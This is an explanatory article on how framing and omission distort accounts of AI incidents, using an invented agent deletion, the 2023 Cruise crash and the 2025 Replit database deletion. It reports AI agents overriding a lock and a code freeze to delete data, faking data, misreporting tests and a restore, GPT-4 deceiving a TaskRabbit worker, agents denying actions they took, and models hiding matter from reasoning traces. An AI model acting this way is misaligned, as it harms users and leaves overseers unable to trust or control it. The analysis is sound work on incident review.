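# Framing and misleading accounts in reviews of AI incidents

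## How an account of an incident differs from its record

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, engineers, regulators, journalists and courts judge the failure, and most of them work from an explanation that someone else wrote. That explanation can mislead them about the cause of the harm or the system's goal even if every sentence in it is true.

The *record* of an incident is what people and machines captured while it happened, such as logs, messages, video and transcripts. An *account* is a later description that selects from the record and explains it. *Framing* means the choices in an account, such as its starting point or its verbs, that can change a reader's judgment while the facts stay the same. Developers, critics and reporters write accounts, and an AI system can produce an account of its own failure. An *AI reviewer* is an AI model that someone uses to read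 records or accounts and judge what happened.

Many recent incidents involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full record of an agent's failure would include the instructions the agent received, the web pages and other outside material it took in, its actions and their times, and the state of its tools before and after. It would also include the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer or action.

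Little of an incident's record reaches the public. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections, consists of news and trade-press reports, so anyone who consults it is reading accounts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in it. Only 5.8% of new incidents since 2023, when the editors began tagging official responses, had one from a developer or deployer. Records also have gaps, and they expire. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an account can easily remain available after the record behind it is gone.

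### One deletion, three accounts

The following incident is invented. A small firm stores scanned documents for its customers on a server that is running out of space.

| Time | What the logs and messages hold |
|---|---|
| Nine days earlier | The firm changes its backup system and discards the old copies. The new backup fails every night because the disk is full, and the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. |
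| Thursday, 16:05 | An engineer gives an AI agent write access to the whole server, which lets it change or delete any file there. |
| 16:10 | She writes: "Free at least 200 GB before tonight." |
| 16:22 | The agent lists the folders by size and age. Its reasoning trace contains the line: "old_scans has not changed in 14 months. Removing it frees enough space." |
| 16:23 | The agent's delete command fails because the folder is locked. |
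| 16:24 | The agent removes the lock and deletes the folder. |
| 16:25 | The agent reports 230 GB free. |
| Friday, 09:30 | A customer asks for a document. The folder held the only copies of 41,000 scans. |

One account of this incident might read: "An AI agent overrode the lock on a folder and destroyed 41,000 customer documents. Nobody had asked it to touch that folder." Another might read: "An engineer gave an AI agent write access to an entire server that had gone nine days without a backup. Within twenty minutes, 41,000 customer documents were gone." A third might read: "During storage maintenance on Thursday, files in an older folder were deleted. The backup had not completed, and some documents could not be recovered."

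Every sentence in all three accounts is true, but readers will probably blame the agent after reading the first, the engineer after the second, and nobody in particular after the third.

Much of the difference comes from where the account starts. The one in which the agent is to blame starts at the lock, at 16:23, while the one in which the engineer is to blame starts with the access she granted. An account that started nine days earlier would draw attention to whoever discarded the old backups. The end point matters too, since an account that stopped at 16:25 would describe a successful job.

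Accounts can also differ in grammar. *Agentive wording* names a doer and an action ("the agent deleted the files"), while the maintenance notice gives only an event ("files were deleted"). The choice of verb matters too, since "deleted" and "destroyed" fit the same command, but "destroyed" suggests violence and perhaps purpose. None of the three accounts gives a motive, though one would be easy to add. The trace supports adding "to free up space" but not "in its eagerness to finish", and many readers would not notice the difference.

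Omissions are harder to catch because a reader has to know the record to see them. The account that blames the agent leaves out the instruction to free space and the access that made the deletion possible, while the one that blames the engineer leaves out the lock. The last choice is how certain to sound. "The agent deleted the folder because it looked unused" presents an inference from one line of the trace as a logged event, and "apparently because" would fit the record better.

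Every account has to leave something out, so even a long one can still mislead. An omission matters if the missing fact would change the reader's answer to the question they are deciding. The lock matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a server again, but less to the customer, who wants to know why there was no backup.

### False, misleading and dishonest

A false statement conflicts with the record. Anyone with the 16:10 message can show that "The engineer told the agent to delete old_scans" is false. A true but misleading statement agrees with the record but leads readers to a false conclusion. "Nobody had asked it to touch that folder" is true, but it suggests that the agent went outside its job, which was to clear space anywhere on the server.

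OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, a model it released in 2023, describes a well-known case in which the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites). The model deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that retellings often omit two facts: a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and the researcher did the browsing because the model could not. The model still deceived the worker, but a reader who knows these facts would credit it with much less initiative. How far the researcher prompted the lie is unknown because the prompts and transcript are not public.

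An account is misleading if it gives readers a false impression, and dishonest if its author also knew of that impression and wanted or at least accepted it. An engineer who writes up an incident at midnight from half the logs can mislead readers in good faith. A reviewer can show that the maintenance notice is misleading by comparing it with the record. To show that it is dishonest, the reviewer would need to know what its author had read, and perhaps who cut the sentence about the lock from a draft.

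### What readers bring to an account

Some distortion comes from the reader's own judgment, and framing can add to it. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable than it was because one now knows it happened. A reviewer who knows the scans were lost sees "has not changed in 14 months" as an obvious sign of an archive, though at 16:22 it fitted a folder of rubbish just as well. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, which is about discussions after training simulations, warns that people who know the outcome oversimplify cause and effect. *Complexity in simulation-based education* attributes this to people giving extra weight to whatever fits the known outcome.

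*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes *outcome bias* as rating the same decision more favourably after a success than after a failure. If old_scans had contained nothing of value, few people would have questioned the engineer's decision to grant access.

A claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, even when they remember the correction. This is called the *continued influence effect*. If a newspaper reports that the engineer had switched off the backup and withdraws the claim a day later, readers who remember the withdrawal may still think of the engineer as careless. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction*, treat the effect as one of the main obstacles to undoing misinformation.

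Courts and review bodies sometimes try to prevent this with instructions. Under an *instruction to disregard*, people must ignore a piece of information altogether, as when a chair tells a panel to forget the newspaper's claim about the backup. Under a *limiting instruction*, they may use the information only for one stated purpose. For example, the panel might be allowed to use the engineer's later apology to establish when she learned of the loss, but not to decide whether she was at fault.

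### Immediate causes and contributing factors

Two people can agree on every event in the table and still disagree about "the cause" because they mean different things by it. The *immediate cause* is the last step that produced the harm, which here was the delete command at 16:24. A *contributing factor* is a condition that made the harm possible, more likely or worse. The wide access, the loosely worded request and the unread alerts were all contributing factors.

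Ezell and colleagues build their method of analysis on this distinction. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, design and the surrounding software), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters) and what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking an input or choosing a poor action. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but in their scheme these errors arise from the system and its context. They list excessive tool access as a contextual factor, and also cite a real case in which an agent with remote command-line access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable.

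A rough test is to ask what would have happened without one of the factors. If the engineer had limited the agent to a folder of temporary files, it could not have deleted the scans. If the backup had worked, the agent would still have deleted them, but the firm could have restored them by lunchtime. Neither answer justifies the 16:24 command. If an account names only the command, readers won't learn about the conditions that could cause the same loss again. Describing only those conditions can hide what the agent did at the lock.

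### Three meanings of "intent"

People who ask whether the agent meant to delete the scans may have any of three things in mind, and each requires different evidence.

They may mean that the reasoning trace states a goal, as it does at 16:22 (to free enough space). A trace is part of the record, but it proves only that the model produced those words. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and asks researchers to test for faithfulness rather than assume it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace, but that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine models often kept producing reasoning after they had settled on an answer.

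*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a reasoning trace affects the answer by planting sentences in the traces of three models. One question, for example, asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and the planted text gave a reason to leave out Einstein. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in over 99% of answers before the planting and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the type of reason, so the words in a trace can change the answer. When asked why the name was missing, the models mostly gave unrelated reasons, although one disclosed the planted reason about 71% of the time when it was plausible. A model's explanation after the event is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

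A trace that shows no bad goal does not prove that the model had none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

"Intent" can also describe behaviour that adapts to obstacles in pursuit of a result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely. An agent intended to cause an outcome *o* with action *a* if, were some other action *a′* guaranteed to cause *o* too, *a′* would be just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were sure of the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.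 Steps towards an outcome also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

Investigators can look for this kind of intent with a *rerun*, which repeats the situation with one factor changed to test an explanation of the behaviour. In one rerun, they could give the agent a server with 200 GB already free. If it then leaves old_scans alone, the need for free space was a reason for the deletion. In another, they could let the agent see that the scans are already corrupted beyond repair but still fill the disk. If it deletes them anyway, their loss was a side effect, like the wreck of Alice's car. In a third, they could unlock the folder beforehand. The agent would presumably skip the unlocking, so on this definition it removed the lock intentionally, as a means to free space.

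Rerunning an incident with a changed prompt can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Under a mechanical reading of their test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence also changed something else, either by revealing what the text was about or by shifting the balance between helpfulness and caution. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring such behaviour from 0 to 4 on five scales, including foresight and persistence over time. They have not yet validated the scores, and they say that a high score would not imply consciousness or personhood.

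The remaining sense of "meant to", and the one many readers assume, is a human-like will. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a human intention is a lasting commitment that narrows what the person will consider later. Parts of that are visible in behaviour, but people usually also assume awareness and a single self that does the wanting. Hal Ashton's criteria in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) include awareness, or at least the potential for it, even for machines. Neither the line in the trace nor the removal of the lock shows that an aware self wanted the scans gone. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model can take on many roles, and compare it to an actor whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. Evidence that a disposition held steady across roles and settings would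 help, but it would hardly settle the question.

Framing can make an agent's behaviour seem more defiant or more routine than the record shows. "The agent decided the lock would not stop it" presents an observed adaptation as defiance, which is not in the record. "A clean-up process removed some files" leaves out that the agent met a refusal and got round it. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only for observable flaws in behaviour, with no claim about a mind behind them. A similarly restrained account of the deletion is that the agent's first command failed, it removed the lock, and it tried again.

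## The Cruise crash of 2023: a report that left out the dragging

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Over the next day, Cruise told reporters and its main regulators about the collision but not the dragging, although more than 100 of its employees had heard about the dragging by 7 a.m. on 3 October.

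Outsiders can follow this almost hour by hour because Cruise (2024) published a review it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she landed, and the Nissan's driver fled.

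Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either.

The car ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her, but for less than a tenth of a second. The software had misread the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than make an emergency stop. An error in its map also kept it from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reached 7.7 mph, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first contact. It stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. The software had not recognised that a person was underneath. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without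 checking.

Cruise therefore had a good defence for the first impact and a poor one for what the car did next.

### What Cruise knew and what it told people

The first misleading accounts worked against Cruise. Early headlines blamed its car and left out the Nissan, and a fire department statement mentioned only a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting her, and its executives spent much of the night trying to correct the story.

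Three agencies matter most in what followed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal road safety agency. The times below are from Quinn Emanuel's review.

| 3 October | What Cruise staff knew | What Cruise told others |
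|---|---|---|
| 12:16–12:53 a.m. | The 14-second video ends before the dragging. | Press staff draft a line about a "complete stop" and post a statement about the crash. |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car appears to have moved with her underneath. | Nothing new. |
| 6:00–7:30 a.m. | More than 100 staff, and then the senior leaders, discuss the dragging. A 45-second video that shows it becomes available to staff at 6:28. | The leaders leave the public statement as it is. |
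| 8:28 a.m. | The head of government affairs belongs to the chat channel but has apparently missed both meetings. | He emails the DMV's director a summary without the dragging. |
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (the review gives both) | One of the two presenters knows. The other later says she did not. | The Mayor's Office sees the video over a poor connection. Cruise does not mention the dragging. |
| 10:30 a.m. | Notes from a preparatory meeting call the car's second movement the "biggest issue". | The video cuts out in front of NHTSA. Cruise does not mention the dragging. |
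| 11:30 a.m. | The chief legal officer attends and later says he did not yet know. | Cruise plays a video for the DMV and does not mention the dragging. |
| 12:05–12:40 p.m. | Engineers show the leaders a chart of the second movement. | At about 12:30, an employee briefs the CPUC by phone and leaves the dragging out. |
| 1:40 p.m. | A lawyer from the morning meeting expects NHTSA to have questions about the second movement. | Cruise sends NHTSA the 45-second video. |
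| 2:37 p.m. | The paralegal who drafted the written report later says he did not know. Two lawyers whose approval he sought had attended the NHTSA meeting. | The report goes to NHTSA without the dragging. |
| 3:30 p.m. | Two of the four presenters have never seen the 45-second video. | City transport, police and fire officials see it clearly and ask about the movement. Cruise confirms it. |

Cruise told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Staff believed this when they drafted the statement. By early morning senior press staff knew that the car had moved again, but the team kept giving reporters the same statement well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended around the moment of impact. ABC News published a version of the statement at 9:48 a.m. Cruise did not drop it until 13 October.

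Quinn Emanuel called the sentence inaccurate. The car did stop for a fraction of a second, but no ordinary reader would understand the sentence that way. Most of Cruise's other statements were true. The Nissan hit her first and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. But a reader who knew only this would conclude that the Cruise car had done about as well as any driver could, because the account ended before the car did anything that a careful driver would not have done.

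At their 6:45 meeting, the senior leaders had considered adding the dragging to the statement. According to one participant, they decided that they would lose credibility by editing what they had already agreed on. The head of communications also wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

NHTSA's rules required Cruise's written report to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise staff edited the draft, changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and adding that she had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane before the Nissan hit her. Nobody discussed whether to include the dragging. Some employees later said they had thought the form covered only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash".

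A second report, due after ten days, repeated the omission, this time because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, and in particular any news of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in one of these reports on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

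### What staff expected the video to do

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video for regulators and wait for questions. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". The plan could work only if the video played to the end and viewers noticed the dragging without being told to look for it. The footage has no sound and shows nine camera views at once, and the presenters talked mainly about the Nissan while it played.

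At the NHTSA meeting, the presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. According to at least two participants, he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. A Cruise lawyer at the meeting told a colleague afterwards that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". NHTSA had emailed before the meeting to ask about the car's movements "following impact", so Cruise staff very likely knew that the missing part mattered to the agency.

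The discussion may even have given the officials the wrong impression. Someone (participants disagree about who) remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, when the car had to stay where it was, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already dragged the pedestrian.

How much of the crash video the DMV saw is still in dispute. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the footage ended at the car's first stop. Of the Cruise participants who remembered which video was played, most said it was the full one, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle the question.

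The afternoon meeting with city officials gives some idea of how the plan worked when there were no technical problems. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The group watched the video as many as six times, and someone asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. One Cruise employee, seeing the footage for the first time, compared the second movement to a "jolt of lightning". Another noticed the car move but did not see the dragging. The video could show the dragging to attentive viewers who could replay it, but telling them about it in one sentence would have been far more reliable.

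### What happened when the omission came out

*Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician. Cruise had declined to add to its original statement. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, and on 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Its order cited both the omission and the danger from the cars, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been open from the start.

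Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company then laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

In December the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for "misleading the Commission through omission" (quoted in Autoblog, 2023). The commission also objected to a Cruise blog post of 24 October, which described the dragging but claimed that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the CPUC and other regulators shortly after the crash. The CPUC did not receive the video until 19 October, and the written answers that came with it still did not mention the dragging. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle.

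In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million under a consent order for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years but could resume it if Cruise broke the agreement.

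### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV suspended its permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It wrote that the evidence so far "does not establish" that anyone had tried to mislead regulators.

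This is weaker than a finding that nobody tried to deceive, but SiliconANGLE reported that the review had found no intentional deceit. Luu, who published notes on the review, read five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four had not read it. Cruise was also less cautious when it summarized the findings, writing in its announcement that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman, where Exponent had written that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

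There is good evidence that Cruise staff did not plan to hide the dragging from regulators. Before the NHTSA meeting, they chose the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". They sent NHTSA a copy that afternoon, about an hour before the incomplete written report, and they answered the city officials' questions. People trying to conceal the dragging would have had little reason to do any of this.

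Quinn Emanuel also relied on a Cruise employee's offer to show the video to the CPUC, but whether he made that offer is less certain. Kong swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that he made no such offer when he phoned her. Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support his claim that he did.

Other evidence is harder to explain away. Interviewees reported hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting had been relieved afterwards, saying something like "we dodged a bullet". Much of this is second-hand. Quinn Emanuel answered that relief does not establish "intent to deceive in the first instance", which is a fair point about the plan for the meeting. But anyone relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging knew that the DMV misunderstood what had happened, and nobody at Cruise called that afternoon to correct the misunderstanding.

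The finding also covers only regulators. Senior press staff knew that the car had moved again while their team was telling reporters that it had come to a complete stop. That looks very much like accepting a false impression, and Quinn Emanuel itself called the company's conduct towards the media "untrue and inappropriate".

Cruise paid for the review, as Welch (2024) noted in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, and this may limit how far it can be relied on for a question like this. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that GM was also a client, and that the review includes nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about its dealings with Cruise. Cruise also had something to gain, since the prosecutors later counted the investigation and its publication in the company's favour.

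The firm was tough on its client, though, and published messages that outsiders might never have seen. The review is probably reliable on what staff wrote and when. It is much weaker on what the regulators saw, because Quinn Emanuel interviewed none of them. Several contractors from the scene and the remote support team declined to talk or did not reply, and the firm could not compel them to, whereas a public investigator with subpoena powers might have.

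The DMV and the CPUC did not have to settle the question of intent, because their complaints were mainly about what Cruise had failed to tell them. The prosecutors did allege intent, and Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent oversight in the written report. But the admission is still compatible with much of what Quinn Emanuel found, because the charge concerned a false record rather than the video briefings, and a company can intend to "influence" an investigation without planning to conceal the dragging altogether. Cruise also made the admission as part of a deal that let it avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence, and the prosecutors' announcement did not name the employees who had the intent.

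## The Replit database deletion of 2025: an AI system's account of its own failure

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's database. Most of what the public heard about why came from the agent itself, whereas at Cruise people wrote the accounts that misled regulators. The agent's user questioned it and posted its answers online. At least two of the answers were false, and a third, that the agent had "panicked", appeared in headlines.

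The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. The agent belonged to Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice called *vibe coding*.

### What happened

Lemkin was building a web app around a database of business contacts and posting about it daily. On 17 July, his eighth day, he wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he meant that it had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and misreported the result of a software test.

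He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr's own write-up, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so nothing would stop the agent from running a command anyway.

On 18 July Lemkin found that the data was gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents his posts in order. He first shared a message in which the agent reported that the database appeared empty, and then others in which it took the blame. The agent also told him he could not get the data back. He tried anyway, and on 19 July he posted that the restore had worked.

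Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and called this "unacceptable". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, and said that Replit had started to separate test databases from live ones.

Until then, Replit had used one database for previews, testing and live data, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and admits its staff had never imagined it. The damage was smaller than many headlines implied. Lemkin told his followers that the data was real but the app was a demo, and he put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

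The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore have screenshots of some of the agent's messages, but no log of its commands. The screenshots show what the agent wrote about the deletion, which needs checking like any other account.

### Which of the agent's statements were true

The fullest text of the messages is in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*.

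| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data. | True. Masad confirmed it. |
| It had broken an instruction to make no changes without permission. | Very likely true. Lemkin says he gave the instruction repeatedly. |
| It had run the command `npm run db:push`. | Replit could check this in its logs, but no log is public. |
| It had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database. | Nothing in the public evidence could confirm or refute this. |
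| It had destroyed "months of work". | False of the app, which was nine days old. |
| A restore was impossible, because it had destroyed every version of the database. | False. The restore worked. |

The agent's explanation is also inconsistent about the order of events. It wrote that it ran the command because the database already looked empty. If so, the data had disappeared before the command ran, and the command cannot have removed it. The agent added that a database tool had reported "No changes detected", which is an odd result just before a command that deletes everything. In another message it said Lemkin had told it to stop, although its first message had placed the loss between two of his sessions.

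These statements may be consistent. For example, an earlier command might have emptied the database before the agent ran a second one in front of Lemkin. Nobody outside Replit can tell without the log, and Masad did not say which command was responsible in the parts of his statement that the press quoted. Yet the agent's answer reads as a complete explanation, with a trigger, an emotion, an action and an apology.

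The false statement about the restore could have done the most harm, because Lemkin might have given up on recovering his data. According to The Stack, Replit's own introductory documentation said that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) also reversed database changes. Masad said the agent made the error because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as quoted by TechTarget. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation.

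If Masad is right, the agent lacked the relevant information and gave a confident answer anyway, which is a serious fault but not a lie. Fortune (2025) reported Lemkin's view that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Lemkin also told the magazine that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

### Why the answer need not describe the cause

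A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, based on the text it has been given. When Lemkin asked what had happened, that text would have included his complaints and at least some of the earlier exchange. It may also have included the agent's commands and their results. If so, the agent could draw on that record to report them.

The model could not look up its reason for the deletion, because the conversation did not store the computation that led to the command. If it had written out some reasoning beforehand, it could reread that, though the text would not be a complete record of the computation. Otherwise it had to produce a reason that fitted the visible events. People often say they panicked after doing something destructive against orders, so the model would be likely to say the same whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

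The explanation could still be right, since the same model produced both it and the command. People can often work out why they took a wrong turn without remembering the decision, and the model might reconstruct its reason correctly in the same way. But a reader cannot tell whether the explanation is correct or merely plausible from how sincere it sounds.

The wording of a question can lead the answer further from the cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a question Lemkin asked the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" This is a leading question because it contains the expected answer. The agent agreed and listed its violations. The wording did little harm here, because the deletion was real and probably did happen without permission and during a freeze.

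A leading question about motive is riskier. After the restore worked, Lemkin asked his followers on X, "Why did Replit 'lie'?" Suppose he had instead asked the agent, without the inner quotation marks, "Why did you lie?" That question presupposes that the agent knew a restore was possible and wanted to hide it. The easiest way for the agent to continue would be to supply a reason, such as fear of blame. The motive would then appear in the agent's own words even though the user had introduced it, and the explanation about missing documentation might never have come up.

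It is unclear whether "panicked" arose in this way. According to heise online, the agent used the word before confirming the deletion "during a code and action freeze", so the question that Tom's Hardware quotes probably did not prompt it. Whatever Lemkin typed just before the agent used the word has not been published.

The tone of the conversation could also have mattered. Lemkin had asked the agent for an apology email the day before, and after the deletion he asked it to rate the severity of its conduct on a 100-point scale. It answered 95. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, calls it "a really bad idea" to force a model to admit a mistake. Investigators should also avoid it because a model under pressure to apologise will probably write an apology, and apologies usually include a motive for the mistake.

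A reviewer who has the full conversation can test for this. They could start several copies from the point before any questioning, ask some "Why did you panic?" and others "Why were you so calm about it?", and compare the answers. If the model describes panic when asked the first question and calm when asked the second, neither answer is evidence of its state when it ran the command.

### How the answer became news

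Some reporters were cautious about the agent's messages. The Register wrote that the screenshots "appear to be" Replit's output, and Fortune wrote that the agent "appeared to mislead" Lemkin. Other outlets reported the agent's explanation, or Lemkin's interpretation of it, as fact.

In its headline, SFist (2025) described the agent as panicking, deleting the data and then hallucinating a cover-up. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent seemed to have "gone rogue" and tried to hide its misdeeds. A reader commenting on that article asked how an AI could panic at all, and whether "bugs" would not be a better word. In a passage reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Fast Company compared the agent to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also wrote in that passage, however, that the data was recovered and that the incident was not a catastrophic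 failure.

The cover-up story depends partly on putting events in the wrong order. On 17 July, before he discovered the deletion, Lemkin complained about fake data and fake reports, which he said covered up bugs. SFist has him saying that the agent fabricated reports and user data after the deletion, to hide it. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the same sequence as SFist. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

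That entry, in a public database, also still records "permanent data loss", repeating a false statement by the agent, although it is dated 19 July, the day Lemkin announced that the restore had worked. 80 Level repeated the agent's false statement about "months of work" in its headline and article, though it also reported the successful restore.

Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* says that the agent erased the database "and then denied doing it". The published messages don't quite support this. In the first one, the agent wrote that "something happened" to clear the data, without mentioning its own part. That was misleading, but the agent took full responsibility when Lemkin pressed it.

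The agent may still have behaved deceptively. Lemkin says it invented data to make a broken program look as if it worked, and an investigator could test this by rerunning the task with and without the bug. If he is right, the fake data is much better evidence about the agent's conduct than its statement that it panicked. But the alleged fabrication was separate from the deletion, and a reader who thinks the agent faked the data to hide the deletion will credit it with far more planning than the evidence supports.

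SaaStr's write-up is a more careful account that identifies the shared database as the main problem, but it also explains that the agent ran destructive commands when it "panicked". The quotation marks do little to stop readers from taking panic as a cause. Readers who blame panic will want a better-behaved agent, whereas blaming the shared database leads to the separation that Replit introduced, which protects live data however the agent behaves.

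### How well AI systems report on themselves

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately change a model's answer, so they know what caused the change. Hao and colleagues did this by planting text, and the models mostly gave unrelated reasons for their answers.

An explanation can also simply misstate what the system did. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated bank. Four AI models of moderate size dealt with customers and could take actions such as refunding a fee or cancelling a loan. Each model worked through 156 cases in five software set-ups, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program checked the actions and messages against the bank's rules and found violations in 287 episodes.

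Two of the same four models then acted as judges and compared what the agents had told customers with what they had done. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes, or about 75, both judges found that the agent had denied an action it had just taken. In a typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit. The agent processed the withdrawal and then told the customer it was too late, so someone reading only the conversation would have seen a correct refusal.

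The denials were most common in the set-up where the model wrote a list of actions and a message to the customer in a single reply. In several of these cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but the withdrawal was already on the list above. This looks more like a failure to go back and fix an error than an attempt to conceal one. The agents made the opposite mistake, claiming something they had not done, in only 0.1% of episodes, according to a simple automated check.

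The 26.1% is approximate. Huyut labelled 100 episodes without seeing the judges' verdicts, and his labels matched their joint verdict on denials well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). With one judge alone, the figure would have been 41.3%. A bigger concern is that every customer sent a scripted second message, regardless of the agent's first reply. Where the right response was a refusal, the customer pleaded for an exception as though the agent had already refused, which may have invited the denial much as a leading question would. Huyut also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models that reason before answering might do better.

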